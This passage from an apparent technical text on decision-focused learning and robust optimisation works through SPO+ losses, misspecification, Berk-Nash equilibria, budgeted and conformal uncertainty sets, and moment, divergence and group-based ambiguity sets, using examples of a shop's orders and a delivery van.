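For the two roads, SPO+ equals $\max(0,\,4-2m)$, where $m$ is A's predicted lead over B in minutes. The loss is 6 if the model puts B ahead by a minute, 2 if it puts A ahead by a minute, and 0 once A's lead reaches 2 minutes. Because the loss falls steadily as the prediction shifts from B, the wrong road, toward A, training can follow that slope to the right choice.

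Liu (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, derives bounds showing that a small excess in SPO+ loss implies a small excess in true regret, and reports experiments on portfolios and classification that favour SPO+ over squared and absolute error. According to Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization*, SPO+ has an optimality guarantee only when the model family is right. They give a small example in which they say SPO+ picks the wrong model, but by their printed formula the loss is 20 for the bad model and 1 for the good one, so SPO+ picks correctly.

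SPO+ does fail in the treatment example. The benefit is the same at $x$ and $-x$, so any sloping line has the same average loss as its mirror image. The average of the two lines is flat, and because the loss is convex, the flat line does at least as well as either. Minimising SPO+ gives a constant prediction of −0.048, so the analyst treats nobody, which is worth 0, compared with 0.033 from least squares. The same argument applies to any convex loss that compares the prediction with the benefit, so finding the rule worth 0.071 requires a non-convex loss.

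### Which approach has the lower regret

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub and Lam, 2023) compares the three methods when data are plentiful. Estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest if the model family contains the truth, and the order reverses if it does not. Experiments that vary the sample size and the degree of misspecification support the comparison.

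Maximum likelihood does better when the family is right because the fitted curve uses all the data, while a percentile of past demand depends mostly on the few days when demand was near that percentile. Suppose demand really did follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, and the shop had a hundred days of records. Ordering the 80th percentile of the fitted curve would have a regret of about 57 cents a day, compared with about 86 cents for ordering the 80th percentile of past demand. This saving of 29 cents a day is much smaller than the 35 euros a day that the bell curve cost the shop when it was wrong.

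In these large-sample results, the order flips as soon as the family is wrong by any amount at all. Elmachtoub and colleagues smooth out this jump by splitting regret into three parts:

- **A part that remains with unlimited data.** It is never larger for integrated learning, which converges to the best decision the family can produce.
- **A part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.** It vanishes for integrated learning, because small parameter errors around the best decision have almost no effect on cost. Maximum likelihood usually converges to a different point when the family is wrong, and there small errors do matter.
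- **A part that shrinks like $1/n$.** It is smaller for estimate-then-optimise if the family is right or nearly right.

With a slightly wrong family, estimate-then-optimise can therefore still make very large regrets less likely, even though integrated learning does better with unlimited data.

Lan and colleagues compare the size of the misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$:

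| Misspecification | Estimate-then-optimise | Integrated learning | Sample average approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the noise | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
| About as large | Most bias, least variance | Middle on both | Least bias, most variance |
| Larger than the noise | Highest regret | Middle | Lowest regret |

In the middle row, any of the methods can perform best, depending on how the model family is wrong. Misspecification does almost no harm if a small change in the parameters can account for the difference between the model and reality, because fitting then makes that change.

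These theorems assume that the records are independent and come from the same distribution as future outcomes, that the cost is non-linear, that there are no features, and that the best decision is not at the edge of what is allowed. An analyst can't use them to determine which row of the table applies, but can compare the methods by cross-validation in problems like the shop's.

### A surrogate that allows for a wrong family

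Bennouna and colleagues designed a surrogate for problems with linear costs that does not need the family to be right, and published a conference version as *Contextual Optimization Under Model Misspecification* (2025). The analyst sets a target $\beta$ for the average true cost. Write $\pi$ for a policy and $\hat c_\theta(x)$ for the costs that model $\theta$ predicts from features $x$. The surrogate is

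$$\ell^\beta(\theta)=\min_{\pi:\;\mathbb{E}[c^\top\pi(x)]\le\beta}\mathbb{E}[\hat c_\theta(x)^\top\pi(x)]\;-\;\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat c_\theta(x)^\top\pi(x)].$$

The first term is the lowest predicted cost among policies that truly meet the target, and the second is the lowest predicted cost of any policy. If the gap is zero, the policy with the lowest predicted cost meets the target.

If the target benefit in the treatment example is 0.05 per case, treating everyone, as the flat line at 0.033 recommends, falls short. The policy that meets the target at the smallest predicted loss treats everyone except the 5.6% of people nearest the middle. By the flat line's predictions, leaving them out gives up 0.0019, which is the gap. The line $x-0.548$ has a gap of zero because the rule it recommends is worth 0.071, which meets the target.

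Bennouna and colleagues prove that the gap is zero exactly when the model's decisions meet the target, provided some model in the family can meet it and each model's recommended decision is unique. If the target is the lowest cost the family can achieve, only the best models have a gap of zero. The analyst doesn't know that cost in advance and so has to try a range of targets.

The surrogate is not convex, but when predictions are linear in the parameters, halving the parameters halves every prediction and therefore the gap. The slope can then be zero only where the gap is already zero, so gradient descent on a smoothed version cannot get stuck at a bad solution, except for a model that predicts zero for everything. That model has a gap of zero but recommends nothing, and the algorithm includes steps to avoid it. The guarantee of reaching a global optimum covers only linear families.

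The tests used artificial problems with 20 unknown costs, each built from 31 products of five inputs. The models could use all 31 products or only 11, 6 or 4 of them. The researchers ran 96 experiments for each case, with 20 training records per experiment. Least squares did best when the models could use all 31 products, in line with the theory. The new method's advantage over least squares and SPO+ grew as the researchers removed products.

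The size of that advantage is uncertain. The researchers tried 96 targets in each experiment and chose among the results by performance on the test data. They describe no separate data for the final comparison, so the winner's curse biases it in their method's favour. They also say they have yet to do more experiments with real data.

### When the system produces its own data

So far the records have not depended on the decisions. A system that keeps learning from the results of its own actions can settle on a wrong model that fits all its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the situation in which this process comes to rest. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and their beliefs are the best fit, among those they consider possible, to the data that the strategies generate. Best fit means the smallest Kullback-Leibler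 divergence. For one decision-maker with a single action $a^*$ and model $\theta^*$, the two conditions are

$$a^*\in\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta^*}[u(a,Z)\mid a],\qquad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid a^*)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid a^*)\big).$$

If the players' models are correctly specified, Nash equilibrium is a special case.

Suppose the shop sets a price $p$ for a product that costs it 2 euros. True sales average $280-20p$ a day. The shop assumes, from an old industry figure, that each extra euro loses only 10 sales, so it models daily sales as $k-10p$ and learns only $k$. Under this model the best price is $k/20+1$.

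The true best price is 8 euros, at which the shop would sell 120 units and earn 720 euros a day. Suppose it starts there by luck. It sells 120 units, infers that $k=200$, and raises the price to 11 euros. It then sells 60, infers that $k=170$, and cuts the price to 9.50. If it keeps refitting to its latest sales, the price settles at 10 euros. The shop then sells 80 units a day, infers that $k=180$, and calculates from its model that 10 euros is the best price. It earns 640 euros a day, 80 less than it could.

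At that price the model correctly predicts average sales of 80. If it also has the right spread of daily sales, its divergence from the truth at that price is zero. No check on these records can reveal the error, and more records at the same price will only make the shop more confident in the model. Integrated learning does not help either, because the records do not show what the shop would have earned at other prices. The shop could find the error by charging 8 euros for a few days. The model would predict average sales of 100, but the shop would make about 120.

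The customers in this example follow the same demand curve throughout. If people also change their behaviour in response to the rule, each retraining changes the behaviour that the model has to predict.

### New conditions and missing features

Decision-focused fitting tailors a model to the conditions in the records, which can make the model more fragile when those conditions change. Suppose the measurements of people who come for treatment shift to being spread evenly between −1 and 0. The rule "treat if $x>0.548$" then treats nobody, and its value falls from 0.071 to 0. Treating everyone, as least squares recommended, is still worth 0.033. To protect against such a shift, the analyst must specify a set of models or distributions, or learn one from data, instead of relying on a single best fit.

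No training objective can close the gap between the best rule the family can express and the best possible rule. In the treatment example that gap is also 0.071, and the analyst can remove it by adding $x^2$ to the model, because the records already contain $x$. The shop's problem is harder because its records don't show when football matches take place. Without the fixture list, it can earn at most 640 euros a day on average, however it fits its model. With the list, it could order 180 units on match days and 80 on other days, and earn an average of 720 euros a day.

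## Protecting a decision against a range of parameter values

Robust optimisation looks for the decision that does best under the worst parameter values in an uncertainty set, instead of relying on the single best estimate of each parameter.

Suppose the shop collects its stock in a van that can carry 700 kilograms. Instead of weighing the crates, the shop uses a model fitted to old delivery notes to predict the weight of a crate of each product. All crates of one product have the same prediction error.

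| Product | Crates | Predicted weight per crate (kg) | Largest error (kg) | Largest error × crates (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 20 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Milk | 10 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Potatoes | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Bread | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

By the predictions, this plan weighs exactly 700 kg. If every prediction is too low by the full amount, it weighs 800 kg.

### The robust counterpart

Write $x_j$ for the number of crates of product $j$, $\tilde a_j$ for the true weight of a crate and $b$ for the van's capacity. The robust counterpart of the capacity constraint requires it to hold for every weight vector in the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$:

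$$\sum_j \tilde a_j x_j\le b\quad\text{for all }\tilde a\in\mathcal U.$$

A range $\mathcal U$ of weights contains infinitely many vectors, and each one adds a constraint. NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* gives the standard way to replace these with a single constraint. All the constraints hold exactly when the one for the worst vector holds, so it is enough to require $\max_{\tilde a\in\mathcal U}\tilde a^\top x\le b$.

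An optimiser still can't use this form directly, because it contains a second optimisation problem. Duality removes the inner problem. If the set is bounded and linear inequalities describe it, as in $\mathcal U=\{\tilde a: D\tilde a\le d\}$, then linear programming duality gives

$$\max_{\tilde a\in\mathcal U}\tilde a^\top x=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{d^\top\lambda: D^\top\lambda=x\}.$$

The minimum on the right is at most $b$ exactly when some feasible $\lambda$ satisfies $d^\top\lambda\le b$. The analyst can therefore drop the minimum, add $\lambda$ to the decision variables and impose $d^\top\lambda\le b$, $D^\top\lambda=x$ and $\lambda\ge0$, which gives an ordinary linear program. If the uncertain parameters are in the objective, the analyst maximises a new variable $t$ and requires the profit to be at least $t$ for every parameter value in the set.

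### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Let $a_j$ be the predicted weight and $\hat a_j$ its largest error. The last column of the van table gives $e_j=\hat a_jx_j$. Each shape of set adds a different safety margin to the predicted load.

Soyster's 1973 set is a box, so every coefficient can take its worst value at once. The margin is $\sum_j e_j$, or 100 kg for the van. In the late 1990s, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski argued for ellipsoids, which leave out the corners of the box, where all the errors are extreme together. The margin becomes $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}$, where $\Omega$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root makes the problem a second-order cone program, which solvers handle well unless some decisions must be whole numbers.

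Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, wanted less caution than the box without giving up linearity. They assumed that at most $\Gamma$ coefficients move against the decision-maker while the rest stay at their predicted values. The margin is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $e_j$, which is the value of a small linear program:

$$\max_{z}\Big\{\sum_j e_jz_j:\ \sum_j z_j\le\Gamma,\ 0\le z_j\le1\Big\}.$$

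Its dual has one variable $\lambda$ for the budget and one variable $p_j$ for each limit $z_j\le1$. Substituting the dual and dropping the "min" as before gives the protected constraint:

$$\sum_j a_jx_j+\Gamma\lambda+\sum_jp_j\le b,\qquad \lambda+p_j\ge\hat a_jx_j,\qquad \lambda,p_j\ge0.$$

For the van at $\Gamma=1$, setting $\lambda=30$, $p=10$ for apples and $p=0$ for everything else satisfies the inequalities and gives a margin of 40 kg, which is the apples' error, the largest of the four. With $n$ uncertain coefficients, the protection adds $n+1$ variables and $n$ constraints. $\Gamma$ can also be a fraction. At $\Gamma=2.5$, the margin is 40 + 30 + half of 20, or 80 kg.

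Suppose the shop keeps the same mix of products and shrinks the order until it satisfies the protected constraint. The last column below assumes that each product's error is independently at the top or bottom of its range, with equal probability.

| $\Gamma$ | Safety margin for the full plan | Share of the plan the van carries | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 kg | 100% | 44% |
| 1 | 40 kg | 94.6% | 19% |
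| 4 | 100 kg | 87.5% | 0% |

At $\Gamma=4$ the budgeted set is the same as the box. An optimiser that could change the mix would do better, for example by cutting apples more than bread.

### The chance of a violation

More than $\Gamma$ coefficients may move, so Bertsimas and Sim bound the probability that the constraint fails anyway. Write each error as $\hat a_j\eta_j$, with $\eta_j$ between −1 and 1, and let $r$ be the smallest of the $\Gamma$ largest $e_j$. Some rearranging shows that a violation requires $\sum_jg_j\eta_j>\Gamma$, where $g_j$ is 1 for the $\Gamma$ largest and $e_j/r\le1$ for the others. For any $\theta>0$, Markov's inequality then gives

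$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le e^{-\theta\Gamma}\prod_j\mathbb E\big[e^{\theta g_j\eta_j}\big]\le e^{-\theta\Gamma+n\theta^2/2}.$$

Choosing $\theta=\Gamma/n$ yields the bound $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n)$. The first inequality requires the errors to be independent, so that the expectation splits into a product, and the second requires them to be symmetric around zero. The errors can otherwise have any distributions within the stated ranges.

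For the van the bound is useless, since at $\Gamma=1$ and $n=4$ it says only that the chance of overload is below 88%. It becomes useful when there are many coefficients, because independent errors partly cancel. The paper also derives a sharper bound from the binomial distribution and uses it to tabulate the $\Gamma$ that keeps the violation probability below 1%:

| Uncertain coefficients | $\Gamma$ in the paper | Share of coefficients | $\Gamma$ from the exponential bound |
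|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% | 30.3 |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% | 42.9 |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% | 136 |

With 100 products and $e_j=1$ kg for each, the box needs a margin of 100 kg and the budgeted set needs 24.3 kg. Under the same assumptions, an ellipsoid has a violation probability of at most $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$, so it needs $\Omega=3.03$ and a margin of 30.3 kg. The budgeted set would also need 30.3 kg under the exponential bound, so its smaller margin comes from a sharper probability bound, not from the set's shape.

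These numbers no longer hold if the errors are even weakly correlated. Suppose all 100 errors have a common cause, such as wet weather that makes every crate heavier, so that each error is the same fraction of its maximum. If that fraction is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the margin of 24.3 kg fails whenever it exceeds 0.243, which happens 38% of the time instead of 1%. A correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of errors raises the failure rate to about 23%, if every error is at one end or the other of its range and their total is roughly normal. The paper's remedy is to treat the common cause as a separate uncertain quantity with one large effect on the whole load.

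Selection can also make prediction errors asymmetric. An optimiser filling a van is more likely to choose products whose predicted weight is too low, so the load tends to be heavier than predicted, even if the errors among all products are symmetric. This is another example of the winner's curse, and a margin based on symmetric errors will be too small.

### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the performance lost under the nominal model by protecting the decision. Bertsimas and Sim measured it on a knapsack problem with 200 items and a weight limit of 4,000, where each weight could be off by 10% in either direction. The best unprotected selection was worth 5,592. With $\Gamma=36.8$, the value fell by 1.54% to 5,506, and the chance of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%. Full box protection lowered the value by 5.5%.

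Their portfolio example has 150 stocks with expected returns from 15% to 20%, and those with higher expected returns are riskier. Without protection, the optimiser puts all the money into the stock with the highest expected return, which could return anything from −9% to 49%. For $\Gamma$ between about 17 and 40, it spreads the money over all 150 stocks, which lowers the expected return by 3.2 percentage points to 16.8%. If returns are independent and equally likely to be at either end of their ranges, this portfolio has less than a 1% chance of earning under 13.7%.

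Full protection again puts everything into a single stock, this time the safest, with an expected return of 15% and a minimum of 12.7%. Diversification doesn't improve the worst case under a box, because a box allows every stock to have its lowest return at the same time. Real stocks often fall together, so the budgeted portfolio would be riskier in practice than it looks here.

### Getting the set from a learned model

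In these examples somebody simply knew the largest possible errors. Conformal prediction is a way to obtain a set from a model's record of mistakes. Yeh (2026), in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations*, uses the split version, which works as follows:

1. Fit the model to one part of the records.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction, such as the absolute error.
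3. Compute the score for each of $M$ other records, the calibration set.
4. Sort these scores and let $q$ be number $\lceil(M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom.
5. For a new case, put every outcome with a score of at most $q$ into the uncertainty set.

If the shop has 99 calibration days and wants 90% coverage, so that $\alpha=0.1$, it takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 24 units and today's forecast is 110, the set runs from 86 to 134. The guarantee is

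$$1-\alpha\le\Pr(\text{the set contains the outcome})\le1-\alpha+\frac1{M+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes no tied scores. It follows from a simple argument about ranks. If today is like the calibration days, today's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. The argument requires the records to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. It doesn't require the model to be right. A misspecified model makes larger errors, so $q$ grows and the set grows with it.

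Yeh points out that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the actual cost of the decision is therefore no higher than the worst-case cost found by solving the robust problem. This holds even if the errors in different coefficients are correlated, because each calibration record contains all of them together.

A single constraint can hold even without coverage, that is, when the uncertainty set does not contain the true coefficients. With 100 independent errors, each at one end of its range, the budgeted set at $\Gamma=24.3$ never contains the true coefficients, because all 100 have moved, yet the constraint still holds 99% of the time. A conformal set relies on weaker assumptions, but in exchange it must contain the whole coefficient vector.

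The coverage is also an average over all cases. Suppose the shop near the stadium always forecasts its ordinary demand of 80 units and asks for 80% coverage. Its set will almost certainly contain only 80. That set covers the 90% of days without a match, which is more than the shop asked for, but it misses every match day.

The score determines the shape of the set. Using the largest error in any coefficient as the score gives a box, and using a distance that accounts for correlations gives an ellipsoid. According to *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the shape and the quality of the predictions together determine how much performance is lost in exchange for robustness. The score can treat overestimates and underestimates differently, which would suit a shop that loses more from a missed sale than from a wasted unit. The analyst must choose the score before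 calibration.

### Training the set together with the decision

An analyst could also learn the score so that the set's shape leads to the lowest-cost decisions. A method that Yeh and his co-authors published in a journal in December 2025 splits each small batch of training records in two. One part determines $q$. For each record in the other part, the program solves the robust problem and computes what the decision would actually have cost. It then adjusts the model by gradient descent on that cost. The gradient passes easily through $q$ because $q$ is the score of one particular record. After training, a fresh calibration set fixes the final $q$ and restores the guarantee.

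The sets can be boxes, ellipsoids or more general convex shapes described by a neural network whose score is convex in the outcome. Duality still turns the robust problem into a convex one. Yeh tested the method on a battery operator who buys and sells electricity at uncertain hourly prices, and compared it with a two-stage method that fits the set first and optimises afterwards. Jointly trained neural-network sets improved the result by up to 42% over the best two-stage box and by up to 209% over the best two-stage ellipsoid. Coverage stayed close to the target for all methods.

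The gains were smaller in an artificial portfolio problem with two assets. At 99% coverage, the average return was 1.48 with jointly trained ellipsoids and 1.41 with the best two-stage method, which used boxes, and results varied by about 0.12 between runs. Jointly trained boxes were no better than two-stage ones. Joint training is also slow, because it requires solving a robust problem for every record. In the battery problem, a pass through the data took 6.3 seconds for boxes, compared with 0.03 seconds for ordinary training.

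Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, keep the set simple and train the predictions instead. Their set is a ball around the predicted costs $\hat c$. After a change in how one measures its size, the robust decision becomes

$$w_\gamma(\hat c)=\arg\min_w\ \hat c^\top w+\frac\gamma2\|w\|^2,$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means more caution. Suppose a company divides its lorries between roads A and B, and the model predicts that A is $m$ minutes faster. With $\gamma=4$, the share sent along A is $\tfrac12+m/8$, up to a maximum of 1. A one-minute lead sends 62.5% along A, whereas the nominal problem would send everyone.

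The robust decision changes gradually with the prediction over much of its range, so gradient descent has a slope to follow, which the SPO loss does not provide. In tests on transport and portfolio problems, Tan and colleagues found that training with the robust decision from the start did as well as or better than training for the nominal decision and adding robustness afterwards, especially with few records, many decision variables or a badly misspecified model. However, the predictions were often less accurate. For their convex surrogate, $\gamma$ must stay below a threshold, or training can settle on a suboptimal model even with unlimited data.

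### Signs of a bad set

If a set is too small, outcomes on held-out records fall outside it more often than $\alpha$. With 144 test records and a 90% target, measured coverage varies by about 2.5 points by chance, so 80% is strong evidence that the set is too small, while 87% is only weak evidence. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, explain that a set comes out too small if the same records are used to shape and calibrate it, because the score has adapted to their particular errors. Distribution shift can also reduce coverage. When Yeh trained on the first 80% of days and tested on the last 20%, coverage fell below the target level, and the flexible shapes tended to do worse than boxes.

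A set that is too large leads to overly cautious decisions. If the shop's demand set runs from 0 to 200 every day, the robust order is zero, since any unit might go to waste. Less extreme cases are harder to notice, but they have two signs: actual costs will be far below the calculated worst case on nearly every record, and shrinking the set will reduce average regret on held-out data.

A set can also have the right coverage and the wrong shape. Suppose milk crates turn out heavy exactly when apple crates turn out light. The two errors in the van then nearly cancel and add at most 10 kg or so, but a box allows for 70. Chen and colleagues learn polygons whose sides face the directions that matter for the decision, and recalibrate them on separate records. They tested these on data about the heating and cooling needs of buildings, with a target of 90% coverage:

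| Set | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal box | 90.7% | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Polygon trained for small area | 90.6% | 0.77 | 0.409 | 0.071 |
| Neural-network set of Yeh | 90.6% | 0.74 | 0.360 | 0.044 |
| Polygon trained for the decision | 90.0% | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

Chen and colleagues trained their polygon for the decision, to lower the worst-case cost. It has the largest area of the four sets and by far the lowest worst-case cost, so an analyst should not choose a set by its size. Its regret is higher than that of the ordinary box, which has the lowest regret of all the methods in this test. A shop that cares about its average profit should compare sets by the costs they lead to on held-out records, then calibrate the chosen set on records not used in the comparison.

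## Protecting a decision against a range of probability distributions

An uncertainty set ignores how often outcomes occur. The demand set from 0 to 200 leads the shop to order nothing, even if it has sold about 100 units a day for years. Distributionally robust optimisation keeps what the shop knows about frequencies. It picks the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$:

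$$\max_x\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_P[u(x,Z)].$$

If $\mathcal P$ contains only the fitted distribution, this is the nominal problem. If it contains every distribution on a given range, the problem is again robust optimisation, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. The useful sets contain more than the fitted distribution but not every distribution on the range.

### Known mean and spread

A moment set contains every distribution with specified averages, usually the mean and variance. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the shop still buys at 2 euros and sells at 10. If demand is normal, the best order is the 80th percentile of demand, about 125 units, and the expected profit is 716 euros.

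Scarf's rule drops the assumption of normality. Write $(Z-x)^+$ for the demand the shop cannot meet, so that its profit is $10Z-10(Z-x)^+-2x$. Then

$$\mathbb E(Z-x)^+=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E|Z-x|-(x-\mu)\big)\le\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(x-\mu)^2}-(x-\mu)\Big),$$

because the average size of a quantity never exceeds the square root of its average square. The expected profit is therefore at least

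$$800+3(x-100)-5\sqrt{900+(x-100)^2},$$

which is highest at $x=122.5$, where it equals 680 euros. No better guarantee is possible. If demand is 85 on four days out of five and 160 on the fifth, its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is 30, and no order earns more than 680.

| True demand | Profit from ordering 125 | Profit from ordering 122.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100 | 716.0 | 715.7 |
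| Worst shape for that order, mean 100 | 679.7 | 680.0 |
| Normal, mean 80 | 541 | 544 |

The two orders are almost the same, but Scarf's rule lowers the forecast from 716 euros to 680, the amount the shop can count on.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that the worst case in Scarf's set is an odd two-point distribution, and that protecting against it can lead to poor results under more likely ones. This matters little at a cost of 2 euros, because the protection costs only about 35 cents. It matters much more at a cost of 9.50 euros, where the worst-case rule is to order nothing because no positive order has a guaranteed profit, even though the shop could earn 19 euros a day from normal demand by ordering about 51 units.

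A wrong mean is a bigger problem. In the last row of the table, mean demand is really 80, and both orders earn far less than the 680 euros that Scarf's rule was supposed to guarantee. The guarantee holds for any shape of demand distribution, but only if the assumed mean is correct. The shop has to estimate that mean, and with nine days of records the estimate has a standard error of 10 units.

Kuhn and colleagues describe moment sets that allow for error in the estimated mean, for instance by letting the mean vary within a box or an ellipsoid around its estimate. If mean demand could be anywhere from 90 to 110, the worst value is 90, the order falls to 112.5 and the guarantee falls to 600 euros. Not knowing the shape of the demand distribution lowered the shop's forecast by 36 euros, and allowing for an error of ten units in the mean lowers it by another 80.

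A set can also contain the true distribution and still lead to a poor decision. At the shop near the stadium, demand is 80 on nine days and 180 on the tenth, so the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 30. Under Scarf's rule, the shop again orders 112.5, which guarantees an average of at least 600 euros. It earns 607.50 on average, but would have earned 640 by ordering 80. The regret of 32.50 euros is only slightly less than the 35 from assuming a bell curve.

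### Reweighting the records

A shop with plenty of records knows more than a mean and a variance. A divergence set starts from a nominal distribution $\hat P$ and contains the distributions whose probabilities do not differ from it too much. The most common version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of misfit that maximum likelihood minimises:

$$\mathcal P=\{P:\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\le r\}.$$

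If $\hat P$ gives each of $n$ records a weight of $1/n$, this set contains only reweightings of the records. The divergence averages $\log(p/\hat p)$, so it is infinite for any $P$ that gives probability to a value not in the records. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite list of values, so the set excludes every continuous distribution, however large the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, conclude that if the true distribution is continuous, such a set contains it with probability zero. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence doesn't help, because $P$ must then give positive probability to each recorded value, which no continuous distribution does.

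The shop's records may be missing a demand value. There is a 35% chance that ten days of records include no match, and in that case no distribution in the set allows for demand of 180.

The worst-case mean can be a valid lower bound on the true mean even if the set does not contain the true distribution, as with the budgeted sets for the van. For a small radius $r$, the worst reweighting lowers expected profit by about $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of profit. Setting $r=1.35/n$ makes this reduction about 1.645 standard errors, so the worst-case mean is approximately the usual 95% lower confidence limit. Kuhn and colleagues review theorems that support shrinking the radius in proportion to $1/n$.

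Gao and Kleywegt raise a different objection, using three greyscale images: the true picture, a low-contrast copy, and a version so dark that most of its detail is lost. They summarise each image by the number of pixels in each of 256 shades. The divergence from the low-contrast copy is 5.05 for the true picture but only 2.33 for the dark version, so any divergence-based set around the copy that includes the true picture must also include the dark version. This happens because the divergence compares pixel counts shade by shade and ignores which shades are close together.

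### Paying to change the probabilities

Suppose three of every ten recorded days were match days. Ordering 180 units earns 440 euros on an ordinary day and 1,440 on a match day, or 740 on average, while ordering 80 earns 640 every day. The larger order earns more on average if matches occur on more than 20% of days. A distribution with 20% match days has a divergence of 0.026 from the recorded one, so the shop orders 180 units if the radius is smaller than 0.026 and 80 if it is larger.

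The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to problems like this. Their multiplier criterion replaces the hard limit with a price. Nature may choose any distribution, but each unit of divergence adds $\lambda$ euros to the shop's score:

$$\max_x\min_P\big\{\mathbb E_P[u(x,Z)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\big\}.$$

The inner problem has an exact solution. A formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove, implies that for any bounded function $f$

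$$\mathbb E_P[f]-\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}[e^{f}]\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P).$$

Putting $f=-u/\lambda$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_P[u]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\ \ge\ -\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{-u/\lambda}\big],$$

with equality when $P$ multiplies the weight of each record by $e^{-u/\lambda}$ and rescales. Nature makes bad days more likely, and the more so the worse they are.

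Under this criterion, the shop's best order is $80+0.054\lambda$, up to a maximum of 180. With $\lambda=1{,}000$ euros the shop orders about 134, and once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1,860 it trusts its records enough to order 180. The order changes gradually with the price $\lambda$ instead of jumping between two values, as it did under the hard limit.

The right-hand side of the last formula is also the criterion of a shop that trusts its model completely but dislikes risk and has an exponential utility function, so we can't tell from a shop's choices alone whether it distrusts its model or dislikes risk. When $\lambda$ is large, the criterion is approximately the mean profit minus the variance of profit divided by $2\lambda$.

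### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk at level $\beta$ is the average of the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes. For a profit $u$ it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(u)=\max_\tau\Big\{\tau-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[\max(\tau-u,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the best $\tau$ is the profit that marks off the worst share. It is also a worst case over an ambiguity set. Let an adversary multiply the weight of any record by at most $1/\beta$. He raises the worst records to that limit until the weights add up to one, which happens when he has covered a share $\beta$ of the records.

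If the shop orders 180, it earns 440 euros on seven of ten typical days and 1,440 euros on the other three. At $\beta=80\%$ it averages the worst eight days and gets 565 euros, which is less than the certain 640 euros from ordering 80. It prefers the larger order only if $\beta$ is above 87.5%.

Kuhn and colleagues report that, more generally, any risk measure that satisfies a short list of consistency conditions equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. But the measure depends on the nominal model, especially its tail, where data are scarcest. With 100 records and $\beta=5\%$, it is the average of the five lowest profits. At the same $\beta$, the measure lies 2.06 standard deviations below the mean if profit is normally distributed, but its worst-case value lies 4.36 standard deviations below the mean if the analyst knows only the mean and standard deviation.

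### Protecting every group

Group robustness lets an adversary change the mix of known groups. If $P_1,\dots,P_G$ are the distributions of outcomes in each group, the ambiguity set contains all their mixtures. The expected value of a mixture is a weighted average, so its minimum puts all the weight on one group, and the problem becomes

$$\max_x\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb E_{P_g}[u(x,Z)].$$

When the groups are ordinary days and match days, the shop orders 80, however common matches are, because customers want less on ordinary days, so those are always the worse group. If the shop judged each group by regret instead, it would order 160, as it did when it minimised its largest regret. A similar problem arises in prediction when outcomes in one hospital are inherently harder to predict. Minimising the worst group's error then concentrates on that hospital, although its error may be hard to reduce.

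The guarantee covers any change in how common the groups are, but not a new group or a change within an existing one. The analyst must also estimate each group's result from that group's records alone, which may be few.

In 2019 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained neural networks to minimise the loss of their worst group on two image tasks and one language task. At first this failed, because the networks fitted every group's training data almost perfectly, so no group had a high training loss left to reduce. With stronger regularisation or shorter training, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points. These tests used the same groups as training. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared group robustness and other methods on data from sources absent from training. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them. Group robustness is therefore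 a reasonable choice when the mix of known groups may change, but these results give little reason to expect it to help with data from an unfamiliar source.

### Moving the records

A Wasserstein set measures how far probability has to travel. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

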